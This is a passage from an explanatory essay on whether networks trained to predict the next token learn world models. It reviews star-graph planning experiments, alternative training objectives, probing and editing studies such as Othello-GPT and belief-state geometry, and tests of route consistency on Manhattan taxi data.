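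Writing the path backwards fixed the problem because each step then has only one possible continuation. The other remedy, called teacherless training, replaces the true beginning of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph. This removes the shortcut but makes the task much harder to learn. The small transformer solved only the simplest graphs this way, and Mamba solved none.

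These results are a problem for the argument from remaining loss. Once a network has learned the shortcut, all its remaining loss is on the first step, 1 bit with two paths and 2.3 bits with five. No easier pattern was left to learn, yet the networks removed this loss by memorising the first step of each training graph instead of learning to trace the path. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also describes this memorisation. Memorising is less useful in ordinary pretraining, where most texts don't appear hundreds of times. But the experiment shows that even when an inference accounts for all the remaining loss, training may not produce it.

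The star graph's implications for detective stories are less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a network trained on novels would write arbitrary plot twists, because it would learn to explain a twist from the earlier events without learning to plan those events. That would be a problem for writing a mystery, but naming the culprit on the last page does not require the network to predict an early token from a later one, because all the clues come before the name. It does require the network to combine several steps without writing them down, which was also the difficulty with the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they have no formal proof, did not test very large models and do not know whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

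### Errors that compound

An older criticism, which LeCun has often made, concerns what happens when a model generates text from its own earlier tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This argument assumes that the network has learned to predict each token well and that one mistake ruins the answer. A program that checks the model's work and goes back after an error could keep many mistakes from ruining the answer.

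On the star graph, the network has never learned the right first step, so such a program has no correct plan to recover. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave their small transformer the correct first node, it completed paths of up to 40 nodes with very few errors. The compounding argument also looks weaker for the reasoning models of 2026, which can correct their own mistakes, because the argument's formula counts a corrected error as a failure.

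### What later experiments found

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with two million graphs and reshuffled the links each time a graph came up. For each number of paths from two to five, all 11 training runs failed. They also failed when the network had to predict only the first node, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had found too. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut takes away help that predicting the other nodes might have given.

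Frydenlund then changed the input by keeping each path's links together and in order and putting the start and goal before the list. Every run with up to five paths now succeeded, even though the training objective was the same. Putting the start and goal first did not help if the links were still shuffled. So the failure comes from the objective and the input format together, and failure in one format does not show that next-token prediction cannot teach the task.

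Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested trees in which the path branches at every step, so the shortcut of predicting each node from the previous one is impossible. Standard training worked better on these trees as they added data or enlarged the network. On star graphs with two paths, its accuracy had stayed at 50% whatever the amount of data. Ordinary stories probably fall between the two, because some sentences follow directly from the previous one but others depend on something a character did many pages earlier.

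### Training a network to predict further ahead

In multi-token prediction, a network predicts several future tokens from the same activations. If it predicts k tokens, the loss at position t is the average

(1/k) × Σₘ log₂(1 / P(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁…xₜ))

where m runs from 1 to k. Setting k to 1 gives next-token prediction. In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, the additional predictions are used only in training, and the finished model still generates one token at a time.

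With 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy on a two-path star graph from 50% to 100%. Huang and colleagues offer an explanation, which they prove for a simplified two-layer transformer on a very small star graph. The extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal for finding the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it, so the network learns to work backwards from the goal even though it writes the path forwards. The researchers saw similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on a larger graph.

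They also tested 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the network must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% with seven-token prediction. The gain was much smaller, from 60% to 65%, on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a way to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, one can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 as (90 × 8) ÷ (50 − 20), where the first step, 90 × 8, makes sense only as part of a plan for the rest.

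Multi-token prediction has limits. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that networks trained to predict four tokens ahead still failed on star graphs with five paths of length five. A network trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly.

Multi-token prediction can also teach a network transitions that never happen. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because both routes end at E, training a small linear model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened its link from A to D, even though no route in the data goes from A to D. The paper's remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two penalties. One pulls the network's forecast of its later activations towards the activations it actually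 reaches, and the other pulls the forecast towards the network's representation of the correct future token.

They measured the effect on street-like graphs by comparing the activations for different routes that had the same next position and the same goal. The average similarity, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction, was 0.22 with next-token prediction, 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 with the added penalties. For unrelated routes it stayed at 0.06 or below. Four-token prediction and the penalties therefore brought the network closer to a single representation for equivalent situations, which a world model requires, but it was still far from having one. These were small transformers trained on graphs with 100 nodes, so the results are weak evidence about language.

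### Predicting the next activations

Teoh and colleagues proposed that a network's activations should also predict its next activations. They trained a second, much smaller network to make this prediction and discarded it after training, except when they used it to speed up text generation.

This approach, next-latent prediction, solved close to 100% of star graphs of three sizes, the largest with seven paths of seven nodes. None of the other objectives tested, including multi-token prediction, solved all three sizes. On a harder version of Countdown, accuracy was 33% with next-token prediction. Predicting one step ahead, next-latent prediction reached 55% and multi-token prediction 39%. With a horizon of eight steps, the two methods were almost equal, at 59% and 57%. Many of the wrong answers ended in a false equation, as if the network had reached the last step with no way to make the target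 and had written the target anyway.

Teoh and colleagues also trained networks on short children's stories, then trained probes to predict words up to 20 tokens ahead from the networks' activations. At long range, the probes were most accurate on networks that had learned to predict their own activations. Those networks evidently kept more information about what was coming, though it could concern the topic or the characters' names as well as the plot.

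The benefits for ordinary language modelling were much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard tests was 58.8% with next-token prediction, 59.2% with the best version of next-latent prediction and 58.7% with multi-token prediction. Both alternatives had a slightly higher loss on the next token, about 3.44 bits compared with 3.40 for next-token prediction. The methods help most on tasks designed to require planning. Either planning seldom helps to predict ordinary text, or these models are too small to benefit from it.

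### Separating memory from prediction

Monea and colleagues kept the next-token objective and changed the network. In a standard transformer, the activations at each token both predict the next token and store information for later predictions. Monea and colleagues suspected that these two functions interfere with each other, so they inserted a special token after each ordinary one. The ordinary token's activations store information, and the special token's activations make the prediction. Later positions can use all the activations from ordinary tokens but only the most recent ones from special tokens.

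The tested networks had between 53 million and 1.68 billion parameters. Separating the jobs lowered the loss at every size, by 0.06 bits per token for the smallest and 0.10 for the largest, and raised average accuracy on standard tests by two to three percentage points. The largest network matched a standard one that had trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. Each training step took up to twice as long, but generating text was only 6 to 10% slower.

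The extra token also gives the network more computation before each prediction, so Monea and colleagues tested a version with the added computation but without separating the jobs. For the largest network, this version achieved about 70% of the reduction in loss, so separation accounts for only about 30%, or about 0.03 bits per token. The result still matters for the second claim. It suggests that the next-token objective already rewards a network for storing useful information, and that the standard design is part of the obstacle. Monea and colleagues did not test whether the stored information was about the world.

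### Reasoning before predicting

A reader of a detective novel can stop and go through the alibis before turning to the last page, but a network in standard training has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) let a model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token of an existing text. The model makes eight attempts at each chosen point, and each attempt earns a reinforcement learning reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

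Dong and colleagues used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and trained only on tokens for which a smaller model's predictions were uncertain. They tested the model on three overlapping sets of tokens. On the hardest set, the share of correct predictions rose from 20.4% for the original model, predicting without reasoning, to 23.8% after training. On the easiest, it rose from 41.6% to 45.1%. When the original model reasoned first without this training, its share on the hardest set fell to 1.4%.

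The new model was also better at solving problems. After further reinforcement learning, it answered 58.3% of a set of test questions correctly, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same training. A third model, made by training the original on the same mathematics text with ordinary next-token prediction, fell to 10.7% and recovered only to 13.0% after reinforcement learning. This is not a fair test of next-token prediction in general, because the original model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and training it on short finished solutions probably disrupted that habit.

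The method takes a lot of compute because the model writes many tokens to predict one. Dong and colleagues tried it only on mathematics, starting from a model that could already reason. *RLP* (2025) describes a method that also rewards reasoning before prediction but works on any text, including ordinary web pages. Both methods use reinforcement learning, so the resulting models are not strictly base models, although the reward still comes from predicting text.

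The small gain on the hardest tokens also bears on the argument from remaining loss. Even after learning to reason before predicting, the model got more than three quarters of those tokens wrong. With better reasoning it might predict some of them, but others may be choices of wording that can't be inferred from the mathematics.

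## What has been found inside networks trained to predict

A low loss shows that a network predicts well, but not how. To find out whether training has produced a representation of hidden state, researchers examine the network's activations. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks trained on board games or artificial processes, because they know exactly what the hidden state is in those cases.

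### Probes and edits

To build a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs and record its activations along with the fact they are looking for, such as whether a square on a board is occupied. They train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can compute more complicated functions.

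A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Even an untrained network's activations depend on its input, and a powerful probe may compute the fact from them itself. Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. A probe may also detect something that accompanies the fact instead of the fact itself. For example, a probe meant to tell whether a scene takes place in London might detect only mentions of the Thames.

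To test whether a network uses the information, researchers interrupt its computation, edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different fact, and let the network finish. If the network uses the representation, its prediction should change to the one that would be right if the new fact were true. A change in the prediction is not enough to show this, because damaging a network also changes what it predicts.

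### A network that has seen only Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves gives the squares where the players put their discs but not the discs' current colours, a hidden state that determines which moves are legal.

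Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing in its input described the grid, the colours or the rules. The researchers trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither version had any post-training.

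In new games, the random-game network's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That version's top-rated move was still illegal just 0.02% of the time in games absent from its training data.

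They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong for 47% of squares. The table shows the lowest error rate that probes reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe on the untrained network can beat blind guessing with an error rate of 25%, so a result like that doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the board. The nonlinear probes did much better on the trained networks, so training had made the board easier to recover.

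For the editing test, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. They repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers tended to restore the original colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the edited board.

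In another 1,000 cases, no legal sequence of moves could produce the edited board. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have included those boards, so the network's predictions must have come from its board representation rather than a stored list of games.

### Mine and theirs

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. To identify the black discs, a linear probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which it cannot do.

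When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "theirs" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes for black and white. Editing also became simpler. To flip a disc, they shifted the activations by a fixed amount in the direction that the probe associated with the other owner. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors. In a student report, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) also recreated linear probes and describes nearly perfect edits.

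The episode shows that a probe can fail because the researchers tested for the wrong property, even when the network has an accurate and simple representation of a closely related one.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. This happened more often as the game went on. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a simpler method that doesn't use the full board may be enough. The network was still using the board, however, because edits to positions after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. It apparently has more than one way to reach the same prediction and combines them.

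### One procedure or many local rules

None of these experiments shows how the network computes the board position. In 2024, researchers who studied the internals of Othello-GPT described its method as a bag of heuristics. This is less tidy than a person's approach, which would be to keep a picture of the position and update it after each move, using one rule for captures that applies everywhere.

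One neuron in the second layer, for example, activates when the latest move is A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It activates regardless of whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record. The network's estimate of a square often swings back and forth between layers before it settles, as one would expect if the network were combining many unreliable rules.

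The researchers found a similar organisation in the second half of the task, where the network computes the legal moves from the board. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs make a move legal. For about three quarters of these, they found a neuron in the later middle layers that almost perfectly detected either the arrangement or a small group of arrangements allowing the same move. Switching off such a neuron lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early on.

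The work was an interim report and did not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure. One reason to doubt this, which Nanda and colleagues point out, is that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. A transformer calculates its activations for all earlier moves layer by layer, so the finished board from one move is available too late to be the starting point for the next. Local rules that work on the whole list of moves at once may be close to the best that this design allows.

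Whether such a collection counts as a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model as a representation that a simple function can read, that the network had to compute, and that affects its predictions. Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets all three conditions, and the definition doesn't require the network to compute it elegantly. The collection is also not a look-up table of games, because there are far too many possible games to store.

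A complete list of the 1,036 arrangements would specify exactly which moves are legal on this board. It would also explain why edits to impossible boards work so well, since each arrangement involves only a line of discs, and an impossible board can still consist of common lines. But some of the rules for tracking colours are approximations that hold in most games. This supports part of Spiegel's objection that the network's rules fit the games in its training data better than they fit Othello.

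The collection of rules lacks generality. Someone who understands captures could immediately play on a ten-by-ten board, whereas a network with separate rules for each square would have no rules for the new squares. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the weak sense, comparable to Andreas's map, but its internal workings give little reason to think it has a strong one.

### Belief states laid out as predicted

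In Othello, the moves determine the board, so its state is never uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained networks represent belief states when the hidden state is uncertain. This is the most direct test of the theory of ideal predictors, because the researchers could calculate in advance what the activations should look like.

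Their main example is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces a stream of the letters A, B and C. Each state has a different most likely letter but can produce any of the three. In one version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The new state then produces its most likely letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. An ideal observer's beliefs change as follows.

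| Letters seen | State 1 (favours A) | State 2 (favours B) | State 3 (favours C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, so each row is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself, because each new letter squeezes the whole pattern towards one corner.

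Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 final-layer activations at each position to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal. The fractal was absent at the start of training and became sharper as the loss fell. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fit was not an artefact of having many activations to choose from.

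One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-letter probabilities determine the belief state exactly, and any network that predicts well must represent those probabilities somewhere. The second example avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats the process. A predictor has to work out where each group of three begins. It gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities before both the first and second bits of a group, but it needs to remember different things at those two points to predict what follows.

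This process has 36 possible belief states, many with identical next-bit probabilities. The distances between belief states in the network's activations closely matched the theoretical distances, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-bit probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. The network therefore kept information that did not affect its next prediction but would affect later ones.

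The researchers could read the belief states only by combining the activations of all layers. Training produced a linear representation of the beliefs even though the task did not require one. Teoh and colleagues showed that a transformer can predict perfectly without having a belief state at every position, and Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose parameters someone set by hand to solve the same three-bit task without a linear representation of the beliefs. However, the trained networks were tiny, and the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The experiments also did not test how the networks updated the belief states.

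### How a transformer approximates the update

The rule for updating beliefs works through a sequence one token at a time, but a transformer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how small transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this. The attention step, which gathers information from earlier positions, treats each earlier letter as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the corrections:

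P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state, zₛ is the letter at an earlier position s, and P(S) is the probability of the state before any letters are seen. Earlier letters count for less. In the version of Mess3 in the table, the correction from a letter shrinks by 45% with each position further back.

Adding corrections gives only an approximate answer. After two As, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After a long run of As, it gives 0.93 instead of the correct 0.82, because it counts every A as fresh evidence even though the earlier ones had already made the later ones likely. Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal after the attention step, and it matched the one they had predicted from this kind of sum. The next part of the layer turned it into the correct pattern. The weights and activations agreed with a calculation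 derived from the theory of prediction and the limits of the network's design, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone.

Shai and colleagues also noted that beliefs about anything as complicated as a board game or a language would need more dimensions than a network has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) suggest how a network could manage with fewer. They ran five three-dimensional processes side by side and combined their outputs into one token, without any sign in the data that there were five. The trained network used about 10 dimensions, which is the number needed to keep a separate belief about each process (2 × 5). Representing every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

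When the researchers linked the processes, so that tracking each one separately lost some information, networks still learned separate beliefs first and expanded them only gradually. A tendency like this would make it practical to track many hidden facts, such as where each character in a story is. It would also cause errors when the facts depend on each other, as when two suspects are each other's alibis. In these experiments, the belief about each process corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so the results show how networks arrange the information they need for prediction but don't show that they keep anything more.

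### From artificial processes to language models

Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to real language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the base model Gemma 2 write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Each state pushed Gemma's activations in a different fixed direction, but the text still looked more or less ordinary. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token in these documents.

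A linear probe on the new network identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the ring. A second network was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state, and a probe on it scored 52% on the same documents. The first probe's success therefore came mostly from recognising how each state affected the words, and less from knowing which state was likely to follow.

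Only the network trained on the ring arranged the eight states in the right order. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 possible circular orders, and the true one fitted the network's activations best. Each token gave only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the hidden variable, but this evidence was present throughout the text. This supports the argument that training can pick up a faint influence if it affects many words.

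In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The model had to infer from the prompt both how the process behaved and which state it was in.

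Linear probes recovered the belief states well in every model, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained clearly more information about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities did. In most cases, the models predicted less well than the information in their intermediate layers allowed. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters typically did about as well as a predictor given the true process but only the last three to five letters, and the smallest Gemma model did no better than a one-letter predictor on 10 of the 40 processes.

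When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence, the model's next-letter probabilities moved to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. They acknowledge that a belief state includes the next-letter probabilities, so the edit might work through that part alone. They also chose processes that the models could predict well. The main text gives the models' names and sizes but not their training stage, so the result can't be credited to next-token prediction alone.

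### Sentiment, places and dates

The search for hidden state in networks trained on human writing began in 2017, when Alec Radford, Sutskever and another colleague at OpenAI found a sentiment neuron in the network trained on Amazon reviews. That network had no post-training, and the neuron passes the editing test. But sentiment is a modest piece of hidden state. It is one of the easiest hidden facts to learn, and one of the most useful for prediction, because a reviewer's opinion affects words throughout a review and shows plainly in many of them.

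The finding encouraged OpenAI to train larger networks on more varied text, starting with the first GPT in 2018. Later research suggested that a single neuron that tracks one feature is unusual. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so each feature is usually spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. That is why Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT by shifting all its activations along a direction instead of setting one neuron.

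In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such directions in base models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They gave the models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and other things, and trained linear probes to estimate the location of each place and the date of each person or work. The probes recovered a rough map of the world and a rough timeline. The models, trained only on text, had thus organised scattered remarks about cities and people into coordinates that no single document had given them.

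This evidence is less clear than in the case of Othello. As with the colour words, a record of which names appear in similar texts would place neighbouring towns, or contemporaries, near each other. The main evidence came from probes, and the network may not use a map that a probe can read when it answers a question about distance. Later work found other shapes, including days of the week arranged in a circle and calendar years along a helix. Jerpelea's ring suggests a reason for some of these shapes, because the order in which its states followed one another in the text shaped their arrangement in the network.

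### Planned rhymes and line breaks

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word.

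When the poem is someone else's, the planned word is hidden state, though it is not a fact about the outside world. A poet often has a rhyme in mind before writing the line, and a reader who guesses it can use it to predict the words that lead up to it. The result also shows that a model trained to give one token at a time can prepare for a token several words away, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed to do on star-shaped graphs. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, including training on its own complete answers, so the experiment can't show that next-token prediction alone taught it to plan.

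Anthropic's study of line breaks also used a finished Claude model, but the model's ability to break lines at a fixed width probably comes from pretraining, since few people would reward a chatbot for it. The network receives tokens without their character counts, so it must also have learned the length of each token to track its position in a line.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander roughly explains why the network represents that position on a curve in six dimensions. A separate dimension for each possible count would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters. A single dimension would use less of the network's capacity, but the network could not distinguish neighbouring values finely enough or easily compare the count with the expected length. Six dimensions is a compromise between these two options. The researchers traced the steps of the calculation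 itself, which is better evidence than a probe that the network uses this representation.

### How much of a world model each result supports

The results differ both in how the networks were trained and in how good the evidence is that they use what they represent.

| Representation | Training | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Next character only | Edits change the tone of the text |
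| Othello board | Next move only | Edits change the legal moves, even on impossible boards |
| Belief states in small transformers | Next token only | Probes, and for Mess3 a traced calculation |
| Hidden variable planted in text | Next token only | Probes |
| Belief states in six language models | Training stage not specified | Edits, which may work through next-letter probabilities |
| Places and dates | Base models | Mainly probes |
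| Planned rhymes | Post-trained | Edits change the line |
| Line length | Post-trained | A traced calculation |

The sentiment neuron and the Othello board clearly meet the weak standard, and both come from networks trained only to predict. The belief states in small transformers come close to meeting it, and are the best evidence that networks keep information about the future beyond the next token. The maps of places and dates and the planted variable show that the information is readable, which is only part of what the weak standard requires. The rhymes and line breaks meet the standard, but the rhymes are weaker evidence of what networks can learn from prediction alone.

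Two results go a little further, because the networks applied a representation to situations that were not in their training data. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves for boards that could never have occurred in training, and the six language models tracked processes invented for the experiment. But the networks were still doing the task they had learned, choosing a legal move or predicting the next token. A world model in the strong sense would also support a different task, such as working out how the game would have gone if one early move had been different, and none of these experiments tested whether a network could do that.

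## Accurate predictors that fail when the task changes

A network trained on driving directions might learn the city's streets or just which turns usually follow which. Either would be enough for ordinary trips, but only knowledge of the streets helps when a road is closed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan to find out what a transformer learns.

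### Directions for taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real rides and a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated three datasets of routes. The first contains the shortest route for each trip. For the second, they varied the street lengths at random to imitate traffic before finding the shortest route. The third contains routes that wander at random. Each training text gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but does not describe the map.

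The network trained on shortest routes had 89 million parameters, and those trained on the other two datasets had 1.5 billion. All of them trained only on next-token prediction. On trips between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The next turn that the networks rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

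### Two tests of consistency

Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model is tracking the game. In one variant of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the game, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network whose next moves are right in every possible situation must have the right rules for whole sequences, but being right in almost every situation guarantees much less.

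They therefore compared longer continuations. The compression test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same directions are legal from then on. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. It fails on a pair if it accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other.

In the distinction test, the two routes lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the correct route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of real differences among those the network finds. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on all three measures.

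| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random routes could tell different situations apart almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat identical ones alike.

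The compression test is strict. A network fails on a pair of routes if it gives one legal turn a probability of 1.1% after the first and 0.9% after the second, because the test's threshold lies between the two values. Such a small difference would hardly affect the network's driving. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test without them. The low scores are therefore more convincing where the network's routes also contain errors.

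### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random routes. Their program started with the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not fit a route to real streets. On the resulting map, some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below.

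To test whether a few random mistakes could have produced such a map, the researchers also inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were worse than occasional random mistakes. However, the map drawn from the network's routes is not a picture of something stored in the network. The program had to fit all the routes onto one map, and a network that gives inconsistent directions may have no single map.

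The detour test is closer to a practical task. At each step, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
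| Shortest, varied lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of them would include at least one. The network trained on these routes failed on 31%, so it seems to have failed after almost any detour. The network trained on random routes did far better. About half its routes were valid even when each step had a 75% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the network rated least likely.

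### How much the training routes explain

Shortest routes never include a detour, so nothing in training affects what the network does after one. Dalla Riva's analysis predicts this kind of failure, where a distinction that made no difference in training matters later. The distinction test is also somewhat unfair to this network, because it would penalize even a perfect predictor of shortest routes for giving almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn. The training data explain less of the low compression score, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination does not depend on how the driver got there.

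Two replications help separate the effect of the routes from the effect of too little training. Teoh and colleagues found that training did not converge after one pass through the random routes, the amount used in the original experiment. After six passes, a standard network scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid when each step had a 75% chance of a detour. Next-latent prediction, which also trains a network to predict its own activations, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. The map from the network trained this way had few false streets, and most of them were local.

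Compression scores predicted poorly how well a network would handle detours. A network trained with another method in the same comparison scored only 0.32 on compression but completed 87% of its routes under detours, slightly more than the standard network.

Zhong and colleagues trained a network on the shortest routes for 30 passes and got almost the same results as the original study, with a compression score of 0.11 and 69% valid routes when there was a 1% chance of a detour. The best of their other training methods reached 0.14 and 73%. That method also raised the average similarity between activations for different routes to the same situation from 0.69 to 0.85, but the network's behaviour changed much less. More training helped with random routes but not with shortest ones, so the choice of routes probably matters more than the amount of training.

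Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games did well on both consistency tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed. Skilled players and efficient drivers avoid most of the situations that would show how the rules work.

This matters for language models because people also write with a purpose and leave out much of what they could have said. But ordinary text is more varied than a set of shortest routes. It includes accounts of wrong turns and failed repairs, and arguments about what would have happened otherwise. It may therefore be better training data than championship games, though the taxi experiment can't show how much better.

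### From orbits to forces

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to problems other than orbits:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same step from Kepler's laws of orbits to Newton's law of gravity.

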